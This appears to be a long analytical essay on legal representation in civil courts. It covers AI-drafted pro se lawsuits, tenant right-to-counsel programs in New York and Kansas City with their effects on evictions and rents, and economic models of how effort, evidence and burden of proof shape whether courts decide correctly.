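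Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that in Santa Clara, the share of self-represented litigants' complaints with signs of AI rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026. About a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI.

### Whether they do any better

Easier drafting would lead to more filings even if AI never improved anyone's chances of winning. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose a claim is worth $5,000. A lawyer would charge $3,500 and win 60 percent of the time, so hiring one loses $500 on average. Someone acting alone would win 20 percent of the time, which is worth $1,000 on average, but drafting would take effort they value at $1,500, so they don't sue. If a chatbot halves that effort to $750 and their chance of winning stays at 20 percent, suing alone is worth $250 on average,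 so they sue.

Shah and Levy's data on results look much like this. The table covers federal cases with a self-represented party that ended within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before widespread AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | About 60% | 63% |
| Settled | About 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Because the number of cases grew so much, settlements still more than doubled, from about 390 a quarter to over 900. Some of those plaintiffs presumably got money they would not otherwise have had. Access can therefore improve even when the success rate stays the same, as *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) also argues.

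Shah and Levy take the stable mix of outcomes as a sign that the quality of cases has not changed much. But the mix could also hold steady if AI draws in people with weaker claims while helping everyone present their claims a little better. These data therefore can't show whether AI helps litigants.

Cohen-Sasson compared freely written civil rights and similar complaints from the same period, scoring them on three features of AI prose: even sentence lengths, typical AI vocabulary and a wide variety of words. Complaints with high scores had a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words, compared with 4.4 for the others. But judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the high-scoring complaints, compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and their cases more often ended before the defendant answered. The win rates were 6.4 and 8.4 percent, but the first figure represents about three wins, too few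 to support a conclusion about the difference.

The AI-style complaints had more of what predicted success in lawyers' briefs but did slightly worse, as one would expect if citations mostly reflect a strong case rather than create one. This does not show that AI hurt anyone. The high-scoring complaints came more often from first-time plaintiffs, and people with weak claims may be more likely to rely on a chatbot because no lawyer would take their cases. Some of the complaints were probably not written by AI, since some filed before ChatGPT also scored above the threshold. Many recent cases are still pending, so quick dismissals are overrepresented among the decided cases.

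The new plaintiffs also were not mainly the poorest. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent after ChatGPT's release, and AI-style complaints were about as likely as other complaints to have a waiver.

Judges disagree about whether AI makes their work easier. *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026) reports that one federal judge and many others find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, several courts complain that checking such filings takes time away from the case itself. Both accounts are plausible, because a chatbot can make a confused story readable and invent a precedent in the same document. Dan Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, worries more about arguments that cite real cases but still shouldn't be relied upon.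 A judge who has learned to distrust AI filings may also treat the use of AI as a bad sign about a case, whereas a lawyer's involvement is a good sign.

Almost all of this evidence concerns the first document in a case, and the outcomes come from cases filed by 2025, with older models. Current models are better, but carrying a case through is still difficult for them. In an October 2026 test that Zhang and colleagues cite, the leading model fully completed only about a quarter of the complex legal tasks. A tenant's case is much simpler, so that figure may understate what a chatbot could do in housing court. To find out, researchers would need to randomly offer tenants a good AI tool and follow their cases to the end, as they have done with offers of a lawyer.

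Such a trial would also have to track what the opposing side files. Shah and Levy found that the average number of docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) in the first 180 days rose by 38 percent in cases with a self-represented party and by 23 percent in cases where both sides had lawyers. Lawyers also seem to be using AI to write more. If a landlord's lawyer can produce extra motions with little work, a tenant with a chatbot will have more to answer than a tenant without one had a few years ago.

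## What happens when every tenant is offered a lawyer

In August 2017, New York became the first American city to promise free lawyers to low-income tenants facing eviction. An experiment that gives lawyers to a few hundred tenants leaves the rest of the court working as before, but a citywide program can have wider effects. Legal-aid offices have to hire quickly and may give each lawyer more cases. Landlords may sue fewer people or choose their tenants more carefully, and judges may start to treat every case differently.

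Some of the benefit in a trial may also come at other tenants' expense. Suppose 1,000 tenants apply to a rent fund that can pay only 500 of them. A trial gives lawyers to 100 of the tenants, and 80 of those get the money. That leaves 420 payments for the other 900 tenants, enough for 47 percent of them, so the trial shows a gain of 33 percentage points. If all 1,000 had lawyers, the fund would still pay 500 and the gain would disappear. Something like this may have happened in Memphis, where lawyers helped their clients get money from a fund that could not pay everyone.

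A large program can also help tenants who have no lawyer. A judge who keeps hearing that landlords' notices are defective may begin to check the notice in every case. Researchers can find such effects only by studying real programs, which cities rarely introduce by lottery.

### New York's rollout by zip code

New York's program offers full representation to tenants with household incomes up to twice the federal poverty guideline. The city introduced it in stages and chose 25 of its 180 zip codes for the first four rounds. In *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, Cassidy and Currie (2022) used this staggered start to study 727,692 eviction cases filed between January 2016 and June 2019.

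In the chosen zip codes, the share of cases in which the court gave the landlord possession fell from 43.2 percent in 2016 to 36.6 percent in the year to June 2019. In the rest of the city it fell from 43.7 to 40.5 percent. The extra drop of about 3.5 percentage points is a first, unadjusted estimate of the program's effect.

The chosen zip codes were poorer than average, but that alone does not bias the comparison, because it uses changes in judgments rather than their levels. It would be misleading if judgments in those areas would have fallen faster anyway. Cassidy and Currie therefore adjusted for events in each borough in each month and for details of the building, the landlord and the claim. They also checked whether landlords had begun to bring different kinds of cases. Of the 53 characteristics they compared, only the share of cases from Manhattan changed noticeably, rising slightly.

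| Outcome | Effect on all cases in the area | Use effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant had a lawyer | 12.4 points more | – |
| Judgment giving the landlord possession | 4.0 points fewer | 32.1 points fewer |
| Warrant of eviction issued | 4.0 points fewer | 32.3 points fewer |
| Formal eviction carried out | 1.0 point fewer | 8.4 points fewer |

The middle column includes all tenants sued in the area, most of whom still had no lawyer. Dividing its 4.0-point drop in judgments by the 12.4-point rise in representation gives the use effect of about 32 points. Having a lawyer also took $877 off the average amount the court ordered a tenant to pay. The average for comparable cases in 2016 was $1,277.

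Formal evictions fell by much less than judgments because only about a quarter of New York's warrants end with a city marshal removing the tenant. Other tenants pay, reach a deal or leave before the marshal comes, and court records don't show whether a tenant stayed or left early.

Most of the drop was in judgments based on a settlement, which lawyers reduced by 22.6 percentage points. With lawyers, judgments against tenants who missed a later court date also fell by 7.8 points. The lawyers probably stopped many tenants from agreeing to a judgment in the courthouse hallway. They had no effect on tenants who never answered the lawsuit, because the program usually reached tenants at their first court appearance.

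Judgments also came almost three months later when the tenant had a lawyer. In Memphis, delay prevented few judgments once the rent money was gone, so the New York gains might also have been temporary. To check, Cassidy and Currie followed each address for 15 months. Landlords did not file more new cases at those addresses, and the reductions in judgments and evictions were about as large as before. This is good evidence that lawyers did not merely postpone these outcomes, though the records could not follow tenants who moved away.

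### How far to trust the New York estimates

The 32-point figure is close to the 38-point use effect in the Manhattan trial of the 1990s, but it may be too high. Court records may miss up to 45 percent of the tenants who had lawyers. If they miss that many, the program gave lawyers to far more people than the records show, and the use effects are only about half as large. The law also entitled every tenant to one brief consultation, whatever their income. Any benefit from that advice would make full representation look more effective than it was. Neither problem changes the 4.0-point drop across all cases, which is the more useful number for a city considering the same program.

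That number also depends on how Cassidy and Currie dated the program's arrival. They looked for a jump in the share of tenants with lawyers, and where there was none, as in several of the chosen zip codes, they treated the program as not having started. Their results therefore describe places where more tenants got lawyers, and a city that passes a law but fails to supply the lawyers should expect smaller effects.

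Ingrid Gould Ellen and three co-authors had earlier found weaker evidence in the same city. Representation rose more in the first ten zip codes than in others, but the association with fewer evictions was weak. They called the results preliminary and did not claim that the lawyers had caused the difference. When Cassidy and Currie applied a similar method to their own data, they found essentially no association with court results.

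They blame the older method, which compared zip-code averages and could not account for differences between individual cases. That is plausible, but it means the large effects appear only after a lot of statistical adjustment. A comparison of only the months just before and after lawyers arrived in a zip code is more reassuring. It shows abrupt drops in possession judgments and warrants. Formal evictions fell faster than before, but without a sharp break.

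The city's own case for the program is weaker, because evictions had been falling since 2011, both in the areas that got the program and in those that did not. The city's Office of Civil Justice considers the program very successful. Marshals carried out 28,849 evictions in 2013 and 16,996 in 2019.

### Who gained most

Lawyers had larger effects for tenants who were more likely to lose, according to the published version of the study, *The effects of legal representation on tenant outcomes in housing court* (2023). The 2022 draft gives figures by neighborhood. In areas with above-median poverty, having a lawyer reduced formal evictions by 12.6 percentage points. The effect was almost twice as large in areas with many noncitizens as in areas with few, perhaps because noncitizens are more afraid to appear in court alone.

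This may explain why an ordinary comparison of New York tenants finds that the rate of possession judgments is only 7.3 percentage points lower for those with lawyers than for those without. If the tenants who found lawyers were mostly those in the worst trouble, that selection hid most of the benefit of having a lawyer.

Cassidy and Currie suggest that the city could achieve more per dollar by concentrating on poorer areas and areas with more noncitizens. In the 2021 fiscal year, the city budgeted $136 million for tenant legal programs and served 42,000 households, or about $3,200 each. Given the estimated effects of using a lawyer, the programs cost roughly $10,000 for each possession judgment avoided and $38,000 for each formal eviction avoided. If the true effects are half as large, both costs double.

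### More tenants than lawyers

New York extended the program to the whole city in 2021. The next year, eviction cases that had built up during the pandemic reached the courts all at once, and short-staffed legal-aid groups struggled to keep up. The estimates above come from a calmer period, when the program covered few zip codes and lawyers represented only about 17 percent of tenants in them, so they can't show what happens when nearly every tenant has a lawyer.

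Since June 2022, Kansas City, Missouri, has promised a lawyer to every tenant facing eviction, regardless of income. The program began with $2.4 million in funding. Wang, McMurtry and Han, in *Investigating the Impact of Kansas City's Tenant Right to Counsel Program*, analyzed court records and questioned two of the three organizations that provide the lawyers. Each lawyer takes two to four new cases a week. When those places are full, the program turns tenants away, and one provider estimated that it had refused nearly 30 percent of requests since 2023. An early effort to advise tenants at a staffed table in the courthouse also ended for lack of money.

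Only 20 percent of Kansas City's tenants had a lawyer in the program's first two years. One provider estimates that the program accepted roughly 70 percent of applicants. If those accepted applicants are the 20 percent who had a lawyer, only about 29 of every 100 tenants applied. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that most tenants without a lawyer never asked for one, even though the court sends information about the program with the summons. If so, the shortage of lawyers, which Wang and colleagues emphasize, can't be the main reason most tenants had no lawyer.

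Washington State has a similar gap. It promises lawyers to low-income tenants, but only 45 percent of evicted tenants had access to one, compared with 97 percent of landlords. As the Pierce County postcard trial showed, many tenants miss the first hearing, where they would normally get a lawyer, so more money for lawyers would not by itself help them.

### When judges change too

Wang and colleagues compared Kansas City with Grandview and Raytown, two smaller cities that it almost surrounds. They are in the same county and have similar populations and housing markets, but their tenants have no right to counsel.

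| Share of eviction cases | Kansas City, before | Kansas City, after | Grandview and Raytown, before | Grandview and Raytown, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant had a lawyer | 6.4% | 20.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Default judgment | 45.9% | 37.5% | 41.5% | 37.3% |
| Eviction judgment | 60.7% | 50.9% | 59.8% | 51.8% |

Eviction judgments fell by nearly 10 points in Kansas City, but also by 8 points in the neighboring cities. After adjusting for the month, Wang and colleagues estimate that the right to counsel reduced eviction judgments by 2.2 points and default judgments by 0.8 points. They report both results as statistically significant.

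That seems too confident. Grandview and Raytown had only about 2,000 cases in each period, so chance alone could move the comparison by around 3 points in either direction. It is also unclear why adjusting for the month would shrink the default estimate to 0.8 points. In the raw figures, defaults fell by 4.1 points more in Kansas City than in its neighbors, and the same adjustment barely changes the results for the other outcomes.

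A drop of 2.2 points is still about what one would expect, since the program gave lawyers to roughly 14 more tenants in every 100. If each lawyer had the effect estimated in New York, judgments would fall by 4.5 points, or by a little over 2 points if the true effect is half as large. The Kansas City study is too small to distinguish either drop from no effect.

The program may have caused part of the drop in the neighboring cities. Missouri requires landlords who sue over unpaid rent to attach the lease and the payment record. Local legal-aid lawyers said that judges used to overlook this rule but began to enforce it after Kansas City passed its law and judges received more training on tenants' rights. The same judges hear cases from Grandview and Raytown, so tenants there could have benefited even without lawyers. If so, comparing Kansas City with these cities would understate the program's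 effect. New York's estimates could have the same flaw, because its housing courts also heard cases from zip codes with and without the program.

The shared decline has other possible explanations. A state website helps tenants prepare court documents, and Missouri's pandemic rent fund set aside $50 million for tenants in Kansas City and Jackson County before it stopped taking applications in January 2023. The program could also have drawn lawyers away from the neighboring cities, which would make it look more effective than it was, but the share of tenants with lawyers in those cities hardly changed.

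The loss of rental aid also makes later results harder to interpret. A consultant's evaluation of Connecticut's right to counsel reported worse results as rental aid ran out. Caspi and Rafkin found the same pattern in Memphis, where they had a randomly chosen comparison group. Evaluations like Connecticut's usually track a program's own clients, so they can't show whether results worsened because the aid ended, later clients had harder cases or the lawyers were busier.

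### Whether rents rise

Some economists argue that tenants as a group end up paying for these programs, with part of the cost falling on tenants who never go to court. A landlord who expects three more months of unpaid rent whenever an eviction goes to court has a reason to charge every tenant a little more or to refuse applicants who look risky.

Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections*, tested this with New York rental listings. They compared apartments within a kilometer of a border between two zip codes, before and after one side got the program. Listed rents on that side rose $6 to $17 a month more than on the other side in the first year, and $22 to $38 more in the second. The second-year increase is 0.9 to 1.6 percent of the average listed rent of $2,362.

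In the years just before the program, rents on the two sides had moved together. Rents then rose more where landlords had filed more evictions, as one would expect if the argument is right. Apartments across the street from each other compete for the same tenants, so the program could have changed rents on the side without it too. Collinson and colleagues still found the increase when they left out the comparison apartments closest to the border.

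They found no sign that landlords screened tenants more strictly. The credit scores of people moving into the program's zip codes did not rise by more than about 3 points, on a scale from 300 to 850. Landlords may still have been concerned about risk but already been using credit reports as fully as they could. Condominium conversions and permits for demolition and new construction also increased slightly, which suggests that some owners took apartments off the rental market.

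Cassidy and Currie found no evidence of higher rents in the court data, but their test could not have detected a 1 percent rise. They measured each area's rent only once and checked whether later cases came from areas with higher rents.

The rent increase is the best evidence for the economists' argument, but it is an increase in advertised rents. About half of New York's rental apartments are rent-controlled or rent-stabilized, so many existing tenants would not have faced the full increase immediately. But Collinson and colleagues report broadly similar effects on advertised rents in Connecticut, so the result does not seem to depend entirely on New York's unusual housing rules.

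### Whether tenants are worse off

Whether the program helps or hurts tenants depends on whether its benefits to them outweigh the higher rents. To compare the two, Collinson and colleagues modeled a renter who signs a lease without knowing their future income. The benefits include more time in the home after missing rent and a lower chance of an eviction judgment. Collinson and colleagues assume that a judgment lowers a tenant's earnings by $3,200 and adds about 26 days in a homeless shelter. They give the benefits extra weight because tenants receive them when their income has fallen.

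They calculate from their smallest estimate of the second-year rent increase that the program left the average tenant household nearly $12 a month worse off. That conclusion would reverse only if the benefits in court were more than twice as large or the rent increase were less than half as large.

The benefits could well be that much larger. The model counts only earnings and housing, not relief from stress, so it can miss much of a lawyer's value. Tenants in Memphis valued a lawyer at far more than the earnings they would keep by avoiding eviction. The average also combines gains and losses that fall on different people, since thousands of households pay slightly more rent to fund a large benefit for a few, most of them poor.

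*The Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Policies* (Abramson 2026) uses a model of San Diego County and reaches a more pessimistic result. In the model, tenants miss rent mainly because of job loss or divorce, which lower their income for a long time. A lawyer gives them longer to recover, but most never do, so the court still evicts them later. Landlords raise rents to cover the cost of the delay, and some poor households can no longer afford to rent. The model predicts that a right to counsel would prevent few evictions, increase homelessness by 13 percent and leave households slightly worse off.

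Nobody has measured that increase in homelessness, and the prediction depends on what lawyers can do in the model. Abramson assumes that lawyers make an eviction take 31 percent longer and lower by 15 percentage points the share of unpaid rent that courts order evicted tenants to repay. Both figures come from a California trial whose validity Caspi and Rafkin question. In the model, a tenant can escape eviction only by starting to pay rent again, so a lawyer can't get a case dismissed for a defective notice or negotiate a deal that the landlord prefers to eviction. New York's lawyers seem to have prevented many judgments in ways the model leaves out.

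Abramson's assumption that most tenants' money problems last is better supported, since it comes from income data and eviction records. It also fits the later part of the Memphis trial. Tenants in San Diego may also have fewer legal defenses than New Yorkers in rent-stabilized apartments. Where the law lets a lawyer do little more than delay an eviction, the model is probably a better guide than New York's results.

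In the same model, help with rent works much better than lawyers. It prevents both evictions and homelessness, and it saves more on homeless services than it costs. Abramson's subsidy is ongoing, so it helps tenants whose income stays low and makes them less likely to miss rent, unlike temporary pandemic rent aid, which did little by itself to prevent evictions.

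## Winning more often and being decided correctly

In Abramson's model, a tenant's lawyer mostly delays evictions that will happen anyway. Campaigners for a right to counsel tend to treat each eviction a lawyer prevents as an injustice avoided. Studies of representation rarely show which view is closer to the truth, because they count wins, judgments and delay but seldom measure accuracy, the share of cases in which the court reaches the result that the law and the true facts require.

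Randomization does not show whether lawyers make decisions more accurate. In the Manhattan trial, courts entered judgments against 52 percent of tenants who were not offered a lawyer and 32 percent of those who were, so the offer almost certainly changed some results. But suppose two courts each hear 100 cases and, without lawyers, rule against 52 tenants and correctly for the other 48. In the first court, 20 of the 52 have a valid defense that they never raise. Lawyers would correct those 20 mistakes, raising accuracy from 80 to 100 percent. In the second, none of the 52 has a defense, but lawyers would win 20 of their cases anyway, lowering accuracy from 100 to 80 percent. A trial would find the same drop in judgments, from 52 to 32 percent, in both courts.

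A trial that finds no difference in wins has the same limitation. In the Harvard unemployment trial, the offer of a lawyer could have helped deserving claimants win and undeserving ones lose without changing the total number of wins much.

### Three wins that mean different things

Suppose a tenant stops paying rent after months without heat and avoids a judgment because she has a lawyer. The lawyer has made the result more accurate, because the law entitles her to a rent reduction and she would otherwise have agreed to pay the full amount.

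Another tenant owes three months' rent on an apartment in good condition, and the landlord has followed every rule. The tenant's lawyer gets two postponements, so researchers who check the court records a month later find no judgment, even though the landlord is still entitled to one. Cassidy and Currie write in *How a program in NYC made a 'huge difference' for poor tenants* (2022) that a lawyer "may only delay the inevitable." Caspi and Rafkin found roughly this in Memphis after the rent fund closed.

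The extra weeks may be very valuable to the tenant, and a lawful postponement is not a mistake. But delay burdens the other side, and it can also hurt the person who is in the right, as it did the wrongly refused claimants in the Harvard trial. When the Memphis fund paid the rent, tenants could stay and landlords got their money. Both sides may have been better off, but the payments did not make the court's decisions more accurate.

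The third person is sued over a credit card that belongs to someone with the same name. A default judgment would be wrong, and a lawyer who gets the case dismissed corrects the error. But win rates count this defendant the same as one who ran up the debt and wins because the debt buyer has lost the contract. Dismissing that second case follows the law, since the creditor has to prove its claim, even though the defendant owes the money. Audits of debt files can reveal missing documents, but they may miss a complete file that names the wrong person.

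### Comparing eviction results with housing inspections

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know what should have happened. Court files are a poor guide when one side has no lawyer, because they often omit facts that side failed to present. Shelterforce's *Stop Subsidizing Bad Landlords* (2016) reports the Essex County count of 80 habitability defenses in 40,000 cases and calls it startling given how common serious housing violations are in the area. The low count almost certainly means many tenants had a valid defense they didn't raise, but it doesn't show how many.

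Summers, in *The Limits of Good Law*, avoided this problem in a study of New York City. She reviewed more than 1,200 case files from 2016 in which a landlord had sued over unpaid rent and the tenant had come to court. For one group of cases, she used the city's inspection records to select apartments with open violations that inspectors had classed as hazardous, such as a defective carbon monoxide detector, or immediately hazardous, such as a lack of heat. These records exist whether or not the tenant mentions the violations to the judge.

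Less than 2 percent of all tenants with valid repair claims got a rent reduction. Where the city had cited the landlord for hazardous conditions, 7 percent did. Summers found no evidence, on the measures she used, that tenants had traded their claims for something else. Tenants with valid claims were no more likely than other tenants to avoid a judgment for possession, and they did not get longer to repay the rent.

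This is the most direct evidence on accuracy in eviction cases, and it suggests the court was deciding most of these claims wrongly. Lawyers probably helped, and a higher win rate in this group at least moves outcomes toward the right result. But only about 27 percent of tenants with both a lawyer and a valid claim got a reduction, according to NLIHC's *Housing Quality Law Underenforced in New York City Housing Court* (2020).

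Summers describes one tenant, Ms. J, who had a lawyer and whose South Bronx apartment had a collapsed bathroom ceiling, mold and mice. The judge repeatedly ordered the landlord to make the same repairs, but the landlord ignored the orders. After more than a year in court, Ms. J agreed to repay all the back rent, even though the repairs still hadn't been done.

Evidence of disrepair doesn't show how large a rent reduction the tenant deserved, and some claims were probably worth very little. Violations the city recorded are stronger evidence, but tenants whose homes the city had inspected may be unusually persistent. Neither problem seems big enough to explain why 93 percent of tenants in homes with hazardous violations got no rent reduction.

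### A lawyer for only one parent

Lawyers can also make results less accurate. Judges considered this possibility in the case of Michael Turner, the South Carolina father jailed over unpaid child support. Turner owed nearly $6,000 and had paid nothing for a year and a half. A family court sentenced him to 12 months but said he could avoid it by paying in full.

In *Price v. Turner* (2010), the Supreme Court of South Carolina held that Turner had no right to a free lawyer, because a man who can end his own imprisonment by paying "holds the keys to his cell door." The court acknowledged that most courts had decided the question the other way. Its reasoning holds only if Turner could pay, which a lawyer might have disputed.

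Princeton University (2022) credits the South Carolina court with a different argument, that a lawyer for one side can make a case "less fair overall." That phrase comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in the same case a year later, not from the state court's opinion. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *Turner v. Rogers* (2011) reproduces the Supreme Court's decision at length.

The justices thought that giving the father a lawyer when the mother had none would create an "asymmetry of representation," delay payments to a family that might need them urgently, and make the court more likely to deny the family support it was owed. They preferred safeguards that focus on whether he could pay, which was the deciding fact.

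The argument depends on the two parents starting out roughly equal. The justices expressly left open cases in which a father owes the money to the state, because the government is likely to have a lawyer and such cases look more like debt collection. By the same reasoning, a tenant's lawyer would usually make an eviction case fairer, since the landlord already has one. The Court relied on reasoning alone, and nobody in the case measured how often having a lawyer on only one side leads judges to the wrong decision.

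### Merits against effort

The justices' worry is easier to assess with a contest model, which economists use for situations where each side's effort raises its own chance of winning and lowers the other's. A simple version is:

Chance that the deserving side wins = m·x ÷ (m·x + y)

In this formula, x is the deserving side's effort and y is the opponent's. The weight of the merits, m, is how much more effective effort is for the deserving side. If m is 3, an hour of work by the deserving side counts as much as three hours by the opponent. With equal effort, the deserving side then wins 75 percent of the time. This falls to 50 percent if the opponent puts in three times as much effort, and to 25 percent if the opponent puts in nine times as much.

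A stronger party's extra effort also helps it win when it is right, so the effect on the accuracy of decisions depends on how often the weaker party is right.

| Stronger side's effort | Weaker side wins when it is right | Stronger side wins when it is right | Accuracy if the weaker side is right in 50% of cases | Accuracy if the weaker side is right in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
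| 3 times as much | 50% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| 9 times as much | 25% | 96% | 61% | 89% |

As the last column shows, inequality can make the court right more often overall if the stronger side is usually right, as creditors may be in debt cases. But the 89 percent figure covers all cases, and the court still gets three-quarters of them wrong when the weaker side deserves to win.

Suppose a landlord puts in three times a tenant's effort, and a free lawyer makes their efforts equal. The lawyer raises the chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent for a tenant who is right, and from 10 to 25 percent for a tenant who is wrong. The share of cases decided correctly rises only if more than three in eight tenants are right, so in this model a legal-aid office has a good reason to screen cases.

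The model also supports the justices' concern about Turner. If two parents are equally matched and each is right in half of cases, the court would decide 75 percent of cases correctly. Giving only the father a lawyer who triples his effort would lower that to 70 percent.

These calculations treat all mistakes as equally bad, though wrongly evicting a family is usually worse than making a landlord wait. The results also depend heavily on m, the weight of the merits. If m were 20 instead of 3, a deserving party would win 95 percent of equal contests and 69 percent of those against an opponent who put in nine times as much.

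### Where the formula comes from

Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, derive a more general version of this formula from a trial. Each side spends resources to produce evidence, and the side with the truth gets stronger evidence for the same resources. The court starts with some belief about who is right and updates it using both sides' evidence. It then rules for each side with a probability equal to its updated belief that the side is right. The simple formula follows if the court starts neutral and each extra dollar or hour adds the same amount of evidence.

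A judge's bias can cancel the advantage of having the better case. If m would otherwise be 3, but the judge starts out thinking there is only a one-in-four chance that the tenant is right, the tenant wins only half the time when both sides put in equal effort.

The outcome also depends on how the judge decides. Suppose the judge starts out neutral and always rules for whichever side looks more likely to be right. A deserving party then wins every time until the opponent spends three times as much, and loses every time after that. In another model, spending only improves each side's chance of finding a decisive piece of evidence. Extra money eventually stops helping, and under some conditions the weaker side's chance of winning can't fall below a certain level. This model may better fit a dispute over one missing receipt.

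*Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) models a lawsuit in which both sides choose how much effort to make. In the model, whether the result matches the defendant's true fault depends on how strongly effort influences the result compared with fault. Theory cannot determine the relative influence of effort and fault in a particular court.

### How well the model fits real courts

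The model fits default judgments well, because a defendant who makes no effort has no chance of winning, however strong the defense. Comparing the two sides' efforts also makes sense, because the outcomes of the unemployment appeals in Washington, D.C., depended partly on whether the opponent had a representative.

Skaperdas and Vaidya assume that the court takes evidence at face value and doesn't ask what either side left out. Many judges in busy civil courts ask very little. But the Chicago eviction judges heard far more defenses when they asked for them, and judges in the Boston unemployment hearings questioned every witness. A judge who asks questions effectively raises m, so the weight of the merits depends on the court as well as the case.

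The weakest assumption is that additional effort keeps improving the odds at the same rate. In the Massachusetts Housing Court trial, lawyers spent about seven times as many hours per case in the full-representation group as in the comparison group. If those hours were the tenant's only effort, the formula would raise an even chance of keeping the home to about 88 percent. The researchers found no clear difference between the groups, though a gain that large would have been hard to miss. Tenants' own work and the court's mediator probably mattered a lot, and the last few hours of a lawyer's time may have added little.

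If influence grows only with the square root of effort, an opponent who puts in nine times as much effort has only three times the influence, and the deserving side's chance of winning falls to 50 percent instead of 25. More effort can even do harm, as some evidentiary tactics may have done in the Washington, D.C., appeals.

Summers's results fit the model in one respect. In the model, a tenant who makes only a twentieth of the landlord's effort has a 13 percent chance of winning with a good case and a 2 percent chance with a bad one. With equal effort, the chances are 75 and 25 percent. The merits therefore make little difference to the chance of winning when the contest is very unequal. But most tenants with lawyers also failed to get a reduction, so the court may have given repair claims little weight. The lawyers may also have settled for something Summers did not measure.

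### Why one receipt can be enough

In some economic theories, the truth can come out even if one side has far more resources. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered parties who can hide evidence but can't fake it. If both know everything relevant and want opposite results, every fact helps one of them, and that party will reveal it. For example, a tenant with a receipt for $800 only needs to show it to prove the payment, even if the landlord's lawyer spends ten more hours on the case.

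The truth can come out even when only one side has the evidence, if the judge is skeptical enough. A landlord who claims unpaid rent but doesn't produce a ledger probably has one that doesn't support the claim. If judges always assume the worst about missing evidence, a party does better to show what it has.

That inference is safe only when the judge knows that the party has the evidence and understands why it matters. The Baltimore report found that many tenants don't know which facts matter, so a judge can learn almost nothing about their cases from their silence. Courts draw the same skeptical inference when they enter default judgments against defendants who may never have received the papers.

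People are also bad at allowing for evidence they can't see. In *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, Esponda and Vespa (2015) gave participants a laboratory task that anyone who understood the problem could easily solve, yet essentially none of them fully corrected for the missing information. Judges have more practice and may do better, but a theory that relies on perfect skepticism sets a high standard for a judge with two minutes per case.

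### Biased juries and selected evidence

In Froeb and Kobayashi's model (*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, 1996), the jury doesn't have to be skeptical to reach the decision it would reach with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence. The jury starts out biased and wrongly assumes that the evidence is a random sample, when each side has picked what helps it.

Suppose, for example, that three-quarters of the possible witnesses to a dispute support the tenant. Each side interviews 40 people and brings only the helpful ones to court, so the tenant brings 30 and the landlord brings 10. The jury sees the correct balance of three to one because the two biased selections cancel out. If the landlord interviews 120 people instead, both sides bring 30, and the tenant's strong case looks even. The tenant's share of the witnesses is then 50 percent, the same figure the contest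 model gives when m is 3 and the opponent makes three times the effort.

The theory therefore gives little reason to expect correct decisions in debt court, where most defendants produce no evidence. Froeb later reached a less optimistic result about cases in which both sides take part. In *Adversarial Decision Making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) modeled a court in which each side offers its own interpretation of shared evidence. The court's decisions favored the side with the less likely, more extreme interpretation. This bias disappeared as the evidence grew or the court became better at judging which interpretation was more plausible, but a short hearing doesn't allow for either.

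### Making the better-informed side prove its case

A court can sometimes use unequal information to its advantage. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared a judge who hears from two opposing parties with one who investigates alone. The adversarial procedure was better even when the investigating judge was, on average, as well informed as the parties, because the judge hearing from the parties could choose which of them had the burden of proof and so would lose if the evidence was inconclusive. Iossa and Palumbo (2002), in *Decision Rules and Information Provision*, summarize Shin's advice as putting the burden on the better-informed side.

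Suppose a judge thinks it equally likely that a tenant did or didn't pay last month's rent. If the rent is unpaid, a landlord with good records can prove it 95 percent of the time. A tenant who has paid can prove it only 40 percent of the time. Neither side would therefore prove anything in 60 percent of cases where the tenant paid and 5 percent of cases where the tenant didn't. So when neither side proves anything, there is about a 92 percent chance that the tenant paid, and the judge should rule for the tenant even though the tenant has presented nothing.

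The earlier working paper, Shin (1997), attributes the advantage to increasing returns, since each improvement in one party's information is worth more than the last. A court can therefore benefit from a big landlord's excellent records if it is willing to hold missing records against the landlord. But the judge has to know which side is better informed and enforce the burden. Courts often fail to do so in debt cases, where the creditor should have the records but can win by default without them. The law can also put the burden on the wrong party, for example when a debtor has to point out that a debt is too old.

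### Paying an advocate for each side

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) asked how to get someone to look for evidence in the first place. In their model, as Iossa and Palumbo describe it, a decision-maker can hire one investigator to study both sides or two advocates to argue one side each. The investigator earns more when either side's cause succeeds. But strong evidence for both sides may cancel out and leave things as they were, so an investigator who has found evidence for one side has little reason to keep looking. An advocate earns more only when their own side wins, which makes it cheaper to motivate a thorough search.

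This is a good argument for having two advocates, but the decision-maker in the model hires and pays both, which American civil courts don't do. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial procedure achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. They also found that it can be the worse choice overall, because each side's investigation depends on its own wealth. Under an inquisitorial procedure, the court leads the investigation and the state can control all the spending. Dewatripont and Tirole's theory therefore supports paying for the missing advocate more than leaving one side without one.

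Advocates also hide evidence that hurts their side. Iossa and Palumbo compare two searches by an honest, neutral investigator with one search by each party. If each search has a 60 percent chance of finding proof of the truth, the investigator reports proof 84 percent of the time. The opposing parties report it 60 percent of the time, because the party it would hurt withholds it. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, also found that neither system is always better, since the parties know more but a court's own investigator is neutral.

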